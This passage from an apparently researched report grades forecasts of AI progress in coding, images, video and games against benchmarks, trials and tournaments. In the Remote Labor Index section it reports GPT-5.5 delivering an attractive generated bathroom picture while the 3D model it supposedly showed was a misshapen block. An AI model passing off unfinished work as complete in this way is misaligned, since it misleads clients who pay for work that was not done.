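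AI agents have been compared directly with people on a narrower kind of work. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took the code released with 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main idea. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a better version of that part. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48. This is impressive against experts, but the agents had a measurable goal and a working program to build on. Researchers also tend to publish code to show that an idea works, and may not have polished it as they would a product.

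### Developers who work with AI

Benchmarks leave out the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. METR measured this in a randomized trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

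The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits. METR thought the real savings were larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. It was also getting hard to find developers willing to work without AI, as the trial required.

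Other measurements differ from the first trial's. *Vibe Coding* cites field experiments in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week, and data from company teams whose code review time rose by 441%. It proposes that AI saves time on new code but saves little, or even adds time, on old and complicated projects. That would fit METR's first trial, though no study in the review was designed to test the idea.

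One large migration fits this pattern less well. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change throughout 50 million lines of existing code in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. But a migration applies similar edits in thousands of places, so it may be one of the easiest jobs in an old project to hand over to AI.

At Anthropic, agents completed 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether they had succeeded, so that figure may be too high. Many employees thought Claude's code had been worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and was now about as good, though Anthropic says they didn't all agree. Such impressions may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

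### Products made by people who can't program

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building programs by describing them and forgetting that the code exists. The developer Simon Willison clarified that the term doesn't apply to someone who has read, tested and understood every AI-written line, even if they typed none of it.

A person who can't read code has to judge a program by trying it. This can reveal a button that does nothing, but an application that lets strangers download its customers' data can look perfect to its owner. For non-programmers, then, the difference between a working draft and a final product is largely faults they can't see.

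*Vibe Coding* documents security failures in applications already in use, and declining quality in large collections of code. It collected security failures only until a pattern was established, so the cases show that vibe-coded products fail in this way, but not how often, or whether products made by small professional teams fail less.

Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, that took place between October 2025 and April 2026. It compared the tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the period. People were giving the agent more ambitious work, but the study provides better evidence of usage than of quality, because the price a freelancer would charge for a job doesn't show whether the agent did it safely.

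Changing a product later requires somebody who understands it. The maintainers of the Rust programming language have banned vibe-coded contributions, and the Linux kernel's maintainers require a label on AI-assisted ones. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program curl, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after worthless AI-written reports took up too much of the maintainers' time. Stenberg also says that skilled people using AI have found deep security flaws that no earlier tool had caught, so his complaint is about people who submit work they can't assess.

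An owner could have a second AI check the code the first one wrote. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes to its own code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. That is useful for a company with engineers to deal with the other two-thirds, but a shop owner with a home-made booking system has nobody to do that.

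### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant, or whether it included scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

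Seven months later Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he narrowed the claim to many teams.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim against his statements and private conversations with employees. It estimated that AI was writing around half of the code Anthropic merged. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if every useful piece of code is counted, including scripts that run only once.

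Anthropic has since published its own count, in which Claude's share of merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because the remaining lines include some that ordinary software generates automatically. For example, if Claude wrote exactly 80% of the lines and ordinary software generated half of the rest, Claude would have written 80 of every 90 lines that came from either Claude or a person, or 89%.

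The evidence about code written outside the AI companies is indirect. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent more than doubled between late 2025 and the following spring. The share must therefore have started below 50%, so most projects showed no sign of an agent around the time of Amodei's deadline. Some of their developers will have used AI in ways that leave no trace, but it looks very unlikely that AI was writing 90% of all code.

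| Reading of "the code" | Share written by AI in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Unknown, almost certainly far below 90% | Missed |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |
| Code merged by some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Met |

AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. That is correct whether "the code" has its ordinary meaning or, more charitably, means only code merged at Anthropic. If a single team were enough to fulfill the forecast, it would be almost impossible to get wrong, since a large company will usually have one team well ahead of the others.

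Amodei's forecast was wrong mainly about the date. Taking the forecast to refer to merged code, Redwood Research expected Anthropic to need nine to 15 months to reach 90%. If Anthropic reached it in June 2026, after 15 months, the pace multiplier would be 0.4, which is Amodei's outer limit of six months divided by 15. Redwood Research took his words to mean a probability of about 65% by that limit. A 65% forecast that fails has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Still, a rise from a few percent to more than 80% in 15 months is very fast, and a reader who dismissed the forecast entirely would have been further from the truth about Anthropic than Amodei was.

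His twelve-month forecast is harder to score because he said only that it "may" happen. It still hadn't happened two months after the deadline, by Anthropic's own count of merged code.

Bessemer, a venture capital firm that invests in programming tools, made a similar forecast with a much later date. Bessemer's *Roadmap* (August 2025) predicted that AI would write at least 95% of code by 2030, and said this was already happening at many of its fastest-moving companies. Like Amodei's forecast, it doesn't define which code it covers. If it covers only AI companies and start-ups, 2030 may be several years too late. The forecast is still open if it also includes banks and government departments, but someone would need to work out how to count their code before 2030.

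### Why the share of lines is a poor measure

The share of code that AI writes can rise without people writing any less. GitHub recorded about 1 billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was on course for about 14 billion a year, according to Anthropic. If people had made all the commits in 2025 and kept making a billion a year, their share would fall to 7% and AI's would rise to 93%, close to Bessemer's figure.

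Anthropic's numbers have the same ambiguity. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer went from 100 lines a day to 800 and Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 160 would still exceed the original 100. Engineers there are probably typing less than they used to, since Claude's true share is above 80% and other software produced some of the rest, but the percentage alone can't show this.

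The extra lines may also be worth less. Redwood Research argues that people use AI to produce a lot of low-value code that takes little effort to produce, and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. A commenter would have expected at least a fourfold gain, because developers are supposed to check what they merge.

Coding is only part of the job in any case. Suppose it takes up half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

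1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to Anthropic's eightfold figure. All of them implied that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that reviewing code has become a new bottleneck. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which also suggests that progress sped up by less than the increase in code.

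None of these figures measures the quality of the software. "Better than full-time developers" is a claim about the finished product, and AI could write 95% of the world's code while developers corrected every piece of it. The share of lines measures adoption, which may be useful for tracking how people work, but it can't show whether either of Sequoia's milestones has been met.

### Grades for the code milestones

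The lenient reading requires AI to produce a working draft of one common kind of software, such as a simple web application, for the draft milestone, and to write better finished code than professionals on well-specified work for the 2030 milestone. The strict reading requires AI to make all the usual kinds of commercial software from a non-programmer's description, without a developer's help.

| Milestone | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
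|---|---|---|
| Draft product from a description by 2025 | Met in 2024, about a year early | Missed; arguably met during 2026 |
| Final product better than full-time developers' by 2030 | Met in 2026, about four years early | Not yet met; open until 2030 |

The first lenient grade is secure because services that turned a description into a working web application were on the market in 2024. On the strict reading, AI fell short at the end of 2025. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, and an ordinary commercial product takes a developer weeks or months. A rough draft requires less than a finished product, so agents may have met the strict reading in 2026. Google's agents built a simple operating system that year, though from a far longer prompt than a non-programmer would write.

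The lenient pass on the 2030 milestone is the most doubtful of the four grades. It rests on the Berkeley benchmark, where the best agent beat researchers' code in 58% of tasks, and on the opinion of Anthropic's employees that Claude's code had caught up with theirs. Neither involves a whole product, so a grader who required one would leave this cell open as well.

On the strict reading, the missing abilities are mostly those that FrontierCode 2.0 tests, such as working out what the user wants but hasn't said and fixing faults nobody mentioned. Even OpenAI's agents often needed a researcher to step in during longer tasks, and a customer who can't program would not have known when to intervene.

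## Images, video and games

The image milestones in Sequoia's chart include finished designs, such as those for products and buildings, by 2025 and work better than that of professional artists, designers and photographers by 2030. These should be easier to grade than the coding milestones, because people can judge a picture without reading or running anything, but a finished design usually also includes files that the picture doesn't show. The chart's last row covers video, 3D and games together, with second drafts in 2025 and personalized films and games in 2030.

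### Five prompts and a three-year bet

The image models of early 2022 could draw most of the objects in a prompt but often mixed up how they were related. A request for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick might produce an astronaut wearing lipstick. The missing skill is compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected such errors to disappear after "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought the models lacked any internal understanding of the world, and that fixing this might require human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it, on terms that Alexander repeats in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 the best image model available would get five prompts and ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one or more of the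 ten pictures was correct in every detail. The prompts were:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
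- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

People tried the prompts several times before the deadline:

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Same pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, in 2025 |
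| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander; the judge agreed he had won |

The dispute began with the second attempt. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, offered to check. Its staff accepted only the cat. They thought the object on the llama's tail looked more like a globe than a bell, the basketball was closer to orange than red, and the robot standing in for the farmer didn't look much like one. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

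By January 2024, Edwin Chen of Surge AI had counted nine correct pictures of the cat out of ten in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, but the raven still had no key and the llama still had no bell on its tail. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters had given a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Some forecasters may have judged the technology fairly well but underestimated how strict Chen would be.

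The terms favored Alexander. He would probably have won even with a model that got each scene right only one time in ten. If its attempts were independent, such a model would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and a 77% chance of doing so on three or more of the five prompts. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, the other bettor said he had noticed this soon after making the bet but wouldn't try to back out. The generous terms didn't affect the result, because ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try.

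The judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander, though he had to attribute the basketball's colour to a yellow tint over the whole picture. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had a strong case about the bet itself, but did not accept that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself had supplied some evidence that it hadn't, since the model still got the picture wrong when he asked for a fox in lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline and a raven holding a key.

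Newer models can handle more complex scenes. In April, Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car behind them. The model also added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", and a client might have rejected the picture because of it.

Alexander was right about the bet, but meeting its terms took longer than the few months he had originally suggested. By his own grading, Imagen 3 was the first model to meet them, 30 months after the bet. Vitor made the larger error in thinking a new kind of AI would be necessary, but anyone who planned around Alexander's original remark would have been about two years too early.

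### Art without labels

In autumn 2024 Alexander also tested how AI images compare with human art, apart from how well they follow a prompt. He showed readers 50 pictures, 24 by human artists from the Renaissance to Basquiat and 26 by image generators, and asked which ones a human had made. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Readers also named a favourite, and six of the ten most popular pictures, including the top two, were AI-made.

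Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of all 11,123 participants in *Beauty Is Human*. Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. Picking at random would have given about 52%, the share of pictures that were AI-made. AI art therefore did about as well as human art, but not better, which is still impressive given that the human art included work by Gauguin.

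Respondents also tended to credit humans with the pictures they liked. They thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people thought the same of those pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures. People who dislike AI art may therefore have enjoyed a good deal of it without knowing.

The test favoured AI in some ways. Hobbyists sent in their best pictures, and Alexander rejected any with mangled hands or garbled text and avoided subjects that generators draw badly. Most of the popular AI pictures were Impressionist, and the test had only one human Impressionist painting, which few people liked. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works took the top two places, though AI kept four of the top ten.

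Professional artists scored 66%, and five people got 49 of the 50 right, which luck can't explain. An artist friend of Alexander's described how she could tell that a picture he particularly liked, of a ruined gateway, was AI-generated. The ornaments didn't resemble anything, even in worn-down form, and one column had a sort of doorway that the other lacked for no reason. She said human painters tend to leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be, whereas the generator had filled it with nonsense. Most viewers of a fantasy painting won't care about such a fault, but it would be a serious mistake in a drawing that a builder has to follow.

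In other comparisons, human work has done better than AI's. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues found that people preferred human art when they could compare works, and attribute some of the contradictions between studies to method (*Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*). *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* (Computer Vision Center, 2026) describes a study in which people outdid Stable Diffusion, a family of image models, in visual creativity. In *Authorship disclosure and consumer perception of AI-generated graphic design*, a 2025 study with 127 participants, people preferred human-made jewellery advertisements overall, but sometimes rated AI-made ones well when they didn't know who had made them.

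INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign in which pictures from a specially designed AI system got higher and more consistent click-through rates than pictures by human designers. The system also beat another AI model that had been optimized only for aesthetics, so a blind art test could have picked a less effective advertisement.

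### Artists who write prompts

The people who made the AI pictures in Alexander's test chose the prompts and selected the results. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) tested how much that kind of direction depends on training. They recruited 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years in the field, and 49 other people with similar education. Everyone used the same image generator and had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words. One task was to reproduce a reference picture as closely as possible, and the other was to make a picture as different from it as possible. The researchers also gave both tasks to the language model GPT-4o.

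A program scored how similar each result was to the reference, with 1 meaning identical. The artists' copies were 0.03 closer to the reference than the other group's, and their new pictures were 0.02 further from it. Both differences are small but real. GPT-4o copied about as well as the artists, and its new pictures were on average 0.05 further from the reference than theirs. The best single result in each task still came from a person, and GPT-4o's pictures varied less.

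The experiment suggests that writing prompts is unlikely to be a lasting human advantage. A language model could already write them in 2024, and an agent can now do so repeatedly without a person. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better artist, because nobody drew anything and the scoring program measured only difference, so an ugly picture could score as high as a beautiful one.

### Work a client would accept

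A commissioned design has to meet a brief, and the client usually needs to edit it later. A logo has to stay sharp on a van as well as on a business card, and a furniture design has to give the maker dimensions. The best evidence on this kind of work is the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI's benchmark of 240 freelance projects.

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project includes a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished version. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional,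 so reviewers now judge each piece of work as a whole.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Reviewers found poor quality, sometimes "child-like", in 45.6% of the failed projects from that period and incomplete work in 35.7%. Some had unusable files or inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The rare successes included logos, advertisements and sound effects.

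Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Agent | Projects accepted | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.92% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

The last three scores come from Scale Labs' leaderboard. The rise from 2.5% to 21.25% in about a year is a gain of 2.35 in log-odds. If log-odds kept rising at that rate, the best agent would score about 74% in late 2027 and about 97% in late 2028.

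That projection is probably too fast, because some of the gains came from giving the agents more resources, which can't keep adding as much every year. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft.

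The three examples from July are close to what Sequoia's image row describes. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone, as a 3D model and as photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 again did best among the agents. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted any of Fable 5's three pieces as finished work.

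GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen, untextured block. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that artists would be easier to replace than programmers, partly because a user can check a picture at a glance. That is true of an illustration, but a client who only glanced at this picture would have paid without knowing that the room had not been designed.

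An AI judge has the same difficulty. The Center for AI Safety built one that inspected the files, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them, but a claim that AI has reached professional quality needs human reviewers.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved dealing with a client, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can revise its work after feedback, such as a comment that a logo is nearly right but should feel warmer. Designers do a lot of their work after such comments, and an image generator that redraws the whole picture may lose the parts the client already liked.

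### Video

Sequoia's chart puts second drafts in 2025, and OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September that year. It could produce speech and sound effects along with the pictures, but its clips lasted only seconds. In *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) consider what a teenager could make in 2026 comparable to a full studio's work in 2020, though only in surface quality. Woodbridge runs a studio that uses these tools, so he has seen more than the selected clips, but he also has a commercial interest in the tools.

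Longer videos are harder to keep consistent. If a generator makes ten-second clips, a one-minute advertisement needs six and a 100-minute film needs 600. If each new clip has a 99% chance of matching the characters and sets in the previous one, the whole advertisement would be consistent 95% of the time, and the whole film about once in 400 attempts. People now make longer AI films by regenerating bad clips, but somebody has to notice the faults, so these films don't show that the generator could have made them alone.

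One of the July examples on the Remote Labor Index was a roughly one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The client supplied only a recorded voiceover. The newer agents produced smoother animation that matched the voice better than before, but it was still short of professional quality. The brief specified flat, simple graphics, which an agent can produce by writing code, so the result is better evidence about cartoons than about realistic film.

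The low acceptance rates are weaker evidence against the 2025 milestone than they seem, because a video that a client rejects could still be a good second draft. The types of failure are more informative. Even with access to Google's Veo 3 generator, some 2025 agents delivered videos that stopped partway through, which light editing can't fix.

### Forecasts of whole films

In November 2023 Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks Animation, recalled that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years. He said he didn't think it would take 10% of that three years from then. Katzenberg was talking about artists and time, though people often repeat this as a forecast of a 90% cut in cost. If "that" means the total labor, 2,500 years of artists' work would shrink to 250. If it means both the number of artists and the schedule, 50 artists would finish in six months, for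 a total of 25 years of work, a 99% cut.

Katzenberg's three years ended in November 2026. The Remote Labor Index can't show whether his forecast came true, because it tests agents working alone and he still expected to employ artists. A studio could settle the question by publishing the hours its artists spent on a finished film and on a similar film from before 2023. Without those figures, even a good-looking film wouldn't show that the forecast was met.

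Elon Musk promised in October 2025 that by the end of 2026 his company xAI would produce a great AI-generated game and a film that was at least watchable. That deadline has not yet passed. "Watchable" is a low standard that a film edited from short clips might meet, and "great" is subjective. Judging the film and game fairly would require knowing at least how many people worked on each.

The research firm Gartner forecast that by 2030 AI would generate 90% of a major blockbuster. Like the share of code that AI writes, this percentage may not measure how much of the work AI does. If a studio used AI to create every background but actors played all the parts, AI might generate most of the pixels while people did most of the work. The prediction market Manifold has a question closer to Sequoia's milestone, on whether AI will be able to make a full, high-quality film from a prompt by early 2028.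 A film that needed a team of editors wouldn't count, and the deadline is about two years before Sequoia's date.

Progress on freelance projects gives only limited support to any of these dates. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, but these projects were typically far smaller than a film. The average project in the index took a professional about 29 hours, while Katzenberg's 500 artists would have worked about five million hours in total.

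### Games and generated worlds

AI can make a game in two ways. An agent can write the code for an ordinary game, or a model can generate what the player sees, one frame at a time.

Systems of the second kind are called world models. The model starts from a picture or a written description. When the player presses a key, the model predicts the next frame from the recent frames and the key press, then displays it. It adds that frame to its input and repeats the process many times a second. The model has learned from video, without anyone programming walls or gravity, that the view swings left when someone turns right and that people generally don't walk through walls.

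An ordinary game's program stores facts, such as the player's health and which doors are open, changes them according to fixed rules and then draws the result. A model that works purely frame by frame stores no such facts, so if an open door is no longer in the frames it can use, the player may come back to find the door closed or missing. At 24 frames a second, ten minutes of play takes 14,400 frames. Even if each frame had a 99.99% chance of preserving some detail, that detail would last the ten minutes only about 24% of the time.

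That makes these worlds pleasant to explore but hard to play games in. A game needs a score that stays correct, objects that remain where the player left them, and opponents that follow the same rules every time. Its designer must also be able to slow one enemy slightly without changing anything else, and a world model has no line of code to edit for that. Roblox, which is experimenting with playable video worlds, has to solve the same problems before they can replace an ordinary game.

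Storing the scene would solve part of the problem, because a stored environment doesn't change when the player looks away. World Labs released Marble, a commercial world model that produces 3D environments, in November 2025. Somebody still has to supply the goals, the rules and the opponents. Woodbridge, whose studio tested Marble before its release, also recalls the head of a games studio describing AI as "an expensive mistake". That is one company's experience, but it is useful to weigh against demonstrations.

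Agents that write ordinary games avoid the memory problem, since the code keeps track of the game's state, but they have trouble with testing. The Center for AI Safety lists playtesting a real-time game among the tasks that are quick for a professional and still out of reach for AI. An agent can confirm that its program runs, but if it can't play the game properly, it can't tell whether a level is impossible or the game is dull.

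Game development makes up about 10% of the Remote Labor Index, graphic design 11%, and video and animation 13%, or about 82 projects in total, according to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*. The leaderboard doesn't show separate results for these categories. But Opus 5.5 succeeded on only 51 projects in the whole index, so even if all of those were among these 82, it failed at least about 31 of them.

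### Grades for images, video and games

Under the lenient reading, a picture alone is enough for the image milestones. It must look finished for 2025, and for 2030 it must beat professionals' pictures in at least one common kind of commercial work. Short videos and simple games are enough for the last row. The strict reading requires complete work of all the usual kinds, including the files behind a design, good enough for a paying client or audience. A person may make light repairs to second drafts.

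| Milestone | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Finished design work by 2025 | Met on time | Missed |
| Better than professional artists, designers and photographers by 2030 | Met by August 2026, at least three years early | Not yet met; open until 2030 |
| Second drafts of video by 2025 | Met on time | Missed |
| Second drafts of games by 2025 | Met on time | Probably missed |
| Personalized films by 2030 | Arguably met in 2026, about four years early | Not yet met; open until 2030 |
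| Personalized games by 2030 | Met by 2025, about five years early | Not yet met; open until 2030 |

GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would be enough to pass the lenient test for finished design work, but the model fails the strict test by a wide margin.

The lenient grade for beating professionals depends on the advertising campaign, in which buyers' clicks decided the result. A grader who counted Alexander's blind test could date the achievement to 2024, but people had selected the best AI pictures for that test, and the favourites were split almost evenly between AI and human work.

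The two lenient grades for games rest on services that could already turn a description into a working web application in 2024, since a simple browser game is a web application. Users could also ask for a personalized game, such as one about their own cat. The grade for films is the weakest in the table because it counts a one-minute cartoon advertisement for tree care, which an agent made from a brief and a recording, as a film. Few people who read "personalized films" in 2022 would have expected that to qualify.

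## Which forecasters have come closest

Grading Sequoia's chart doesn't show whether other forecasters would have done better. Comparing forecasters requires several groups' answers to the same question and an outcome that anyone can look up. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Since 2021, a few contests and surveys have started to fill this gap, mostly by asking what score AI would reach on a benchmark by a given date.

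Older forecasts don't clearly err toward expecting progress too early or too late. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions about AI that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto compared the accuracy of shorter and longer forecasts, but deadlines more than five years away had not yet passed, so the comparison is of little help in judging the longest ones. Prieto also cites a 2021 review of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looks back at the 2016 survey of researchers, judged their dates "just right" overall.

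### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned on the platform Hypermind. One was for the top score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but a Google model scored 50.3%.

They had also predicted 52% for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold at the time. AI almost reached that score three years early. In the first year, the score rose more than seven times as fast as they had predicted when measured in percentage points, and about 3.9 times as fast in log-odds, so the forecast was badly wrong on either scale.

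The forecasters expected 57% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, but the best model got about 68%, again far outside the range they considered likely. They did better on two image and video recognition tests, where the results were unusual but not extreme.

Hypermind's software may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. A participant commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter. Even without the limit, this participant would very likely have put 50.3% above the 95th percentile. Another reader noted that the forecasters had only two earlier results, from GPT-2 and GPT-3, too few to reveal a trend.

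After this miss, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June. AI scored 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he concluded that he and the Metaculus crowd had done best of the groups he compared, and that both were well calibrated. This conclusion rests on only two results, and he was one of the forecasters he was judging. Still, both results fell near the middle of his range, a year after the Hypermind forecasters had missed on the same two tests by a wide margin.

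### The Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They also exchanged arguments, because the organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

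By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and its companion article, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four concerned AI's performance on tests, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

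| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the figures in the first three rows are the chances of AI scoring at least as high as it did, a forecast with the right median would have given 50%. By that measure, the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was very close, and their forecasts for the other two scores were low but reasonable. The superforecasters were clearly too low on all three, and both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad.

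Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have done better than the experts on some other topics. Two climate questions are examples. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups overestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by less. A general habit of doubting new technology would explain why they were more accurate than the experts on these questions and less accurate on AI.

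Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

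Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risks to humanity. This evidence therefore doesn't suggest that someone who was right about a benchmark in 2024 will be better at forecasting the rest of the century.

### The AI 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began asking its readers to predict the coming year. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The pace multipliers below follow from its figures:

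| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
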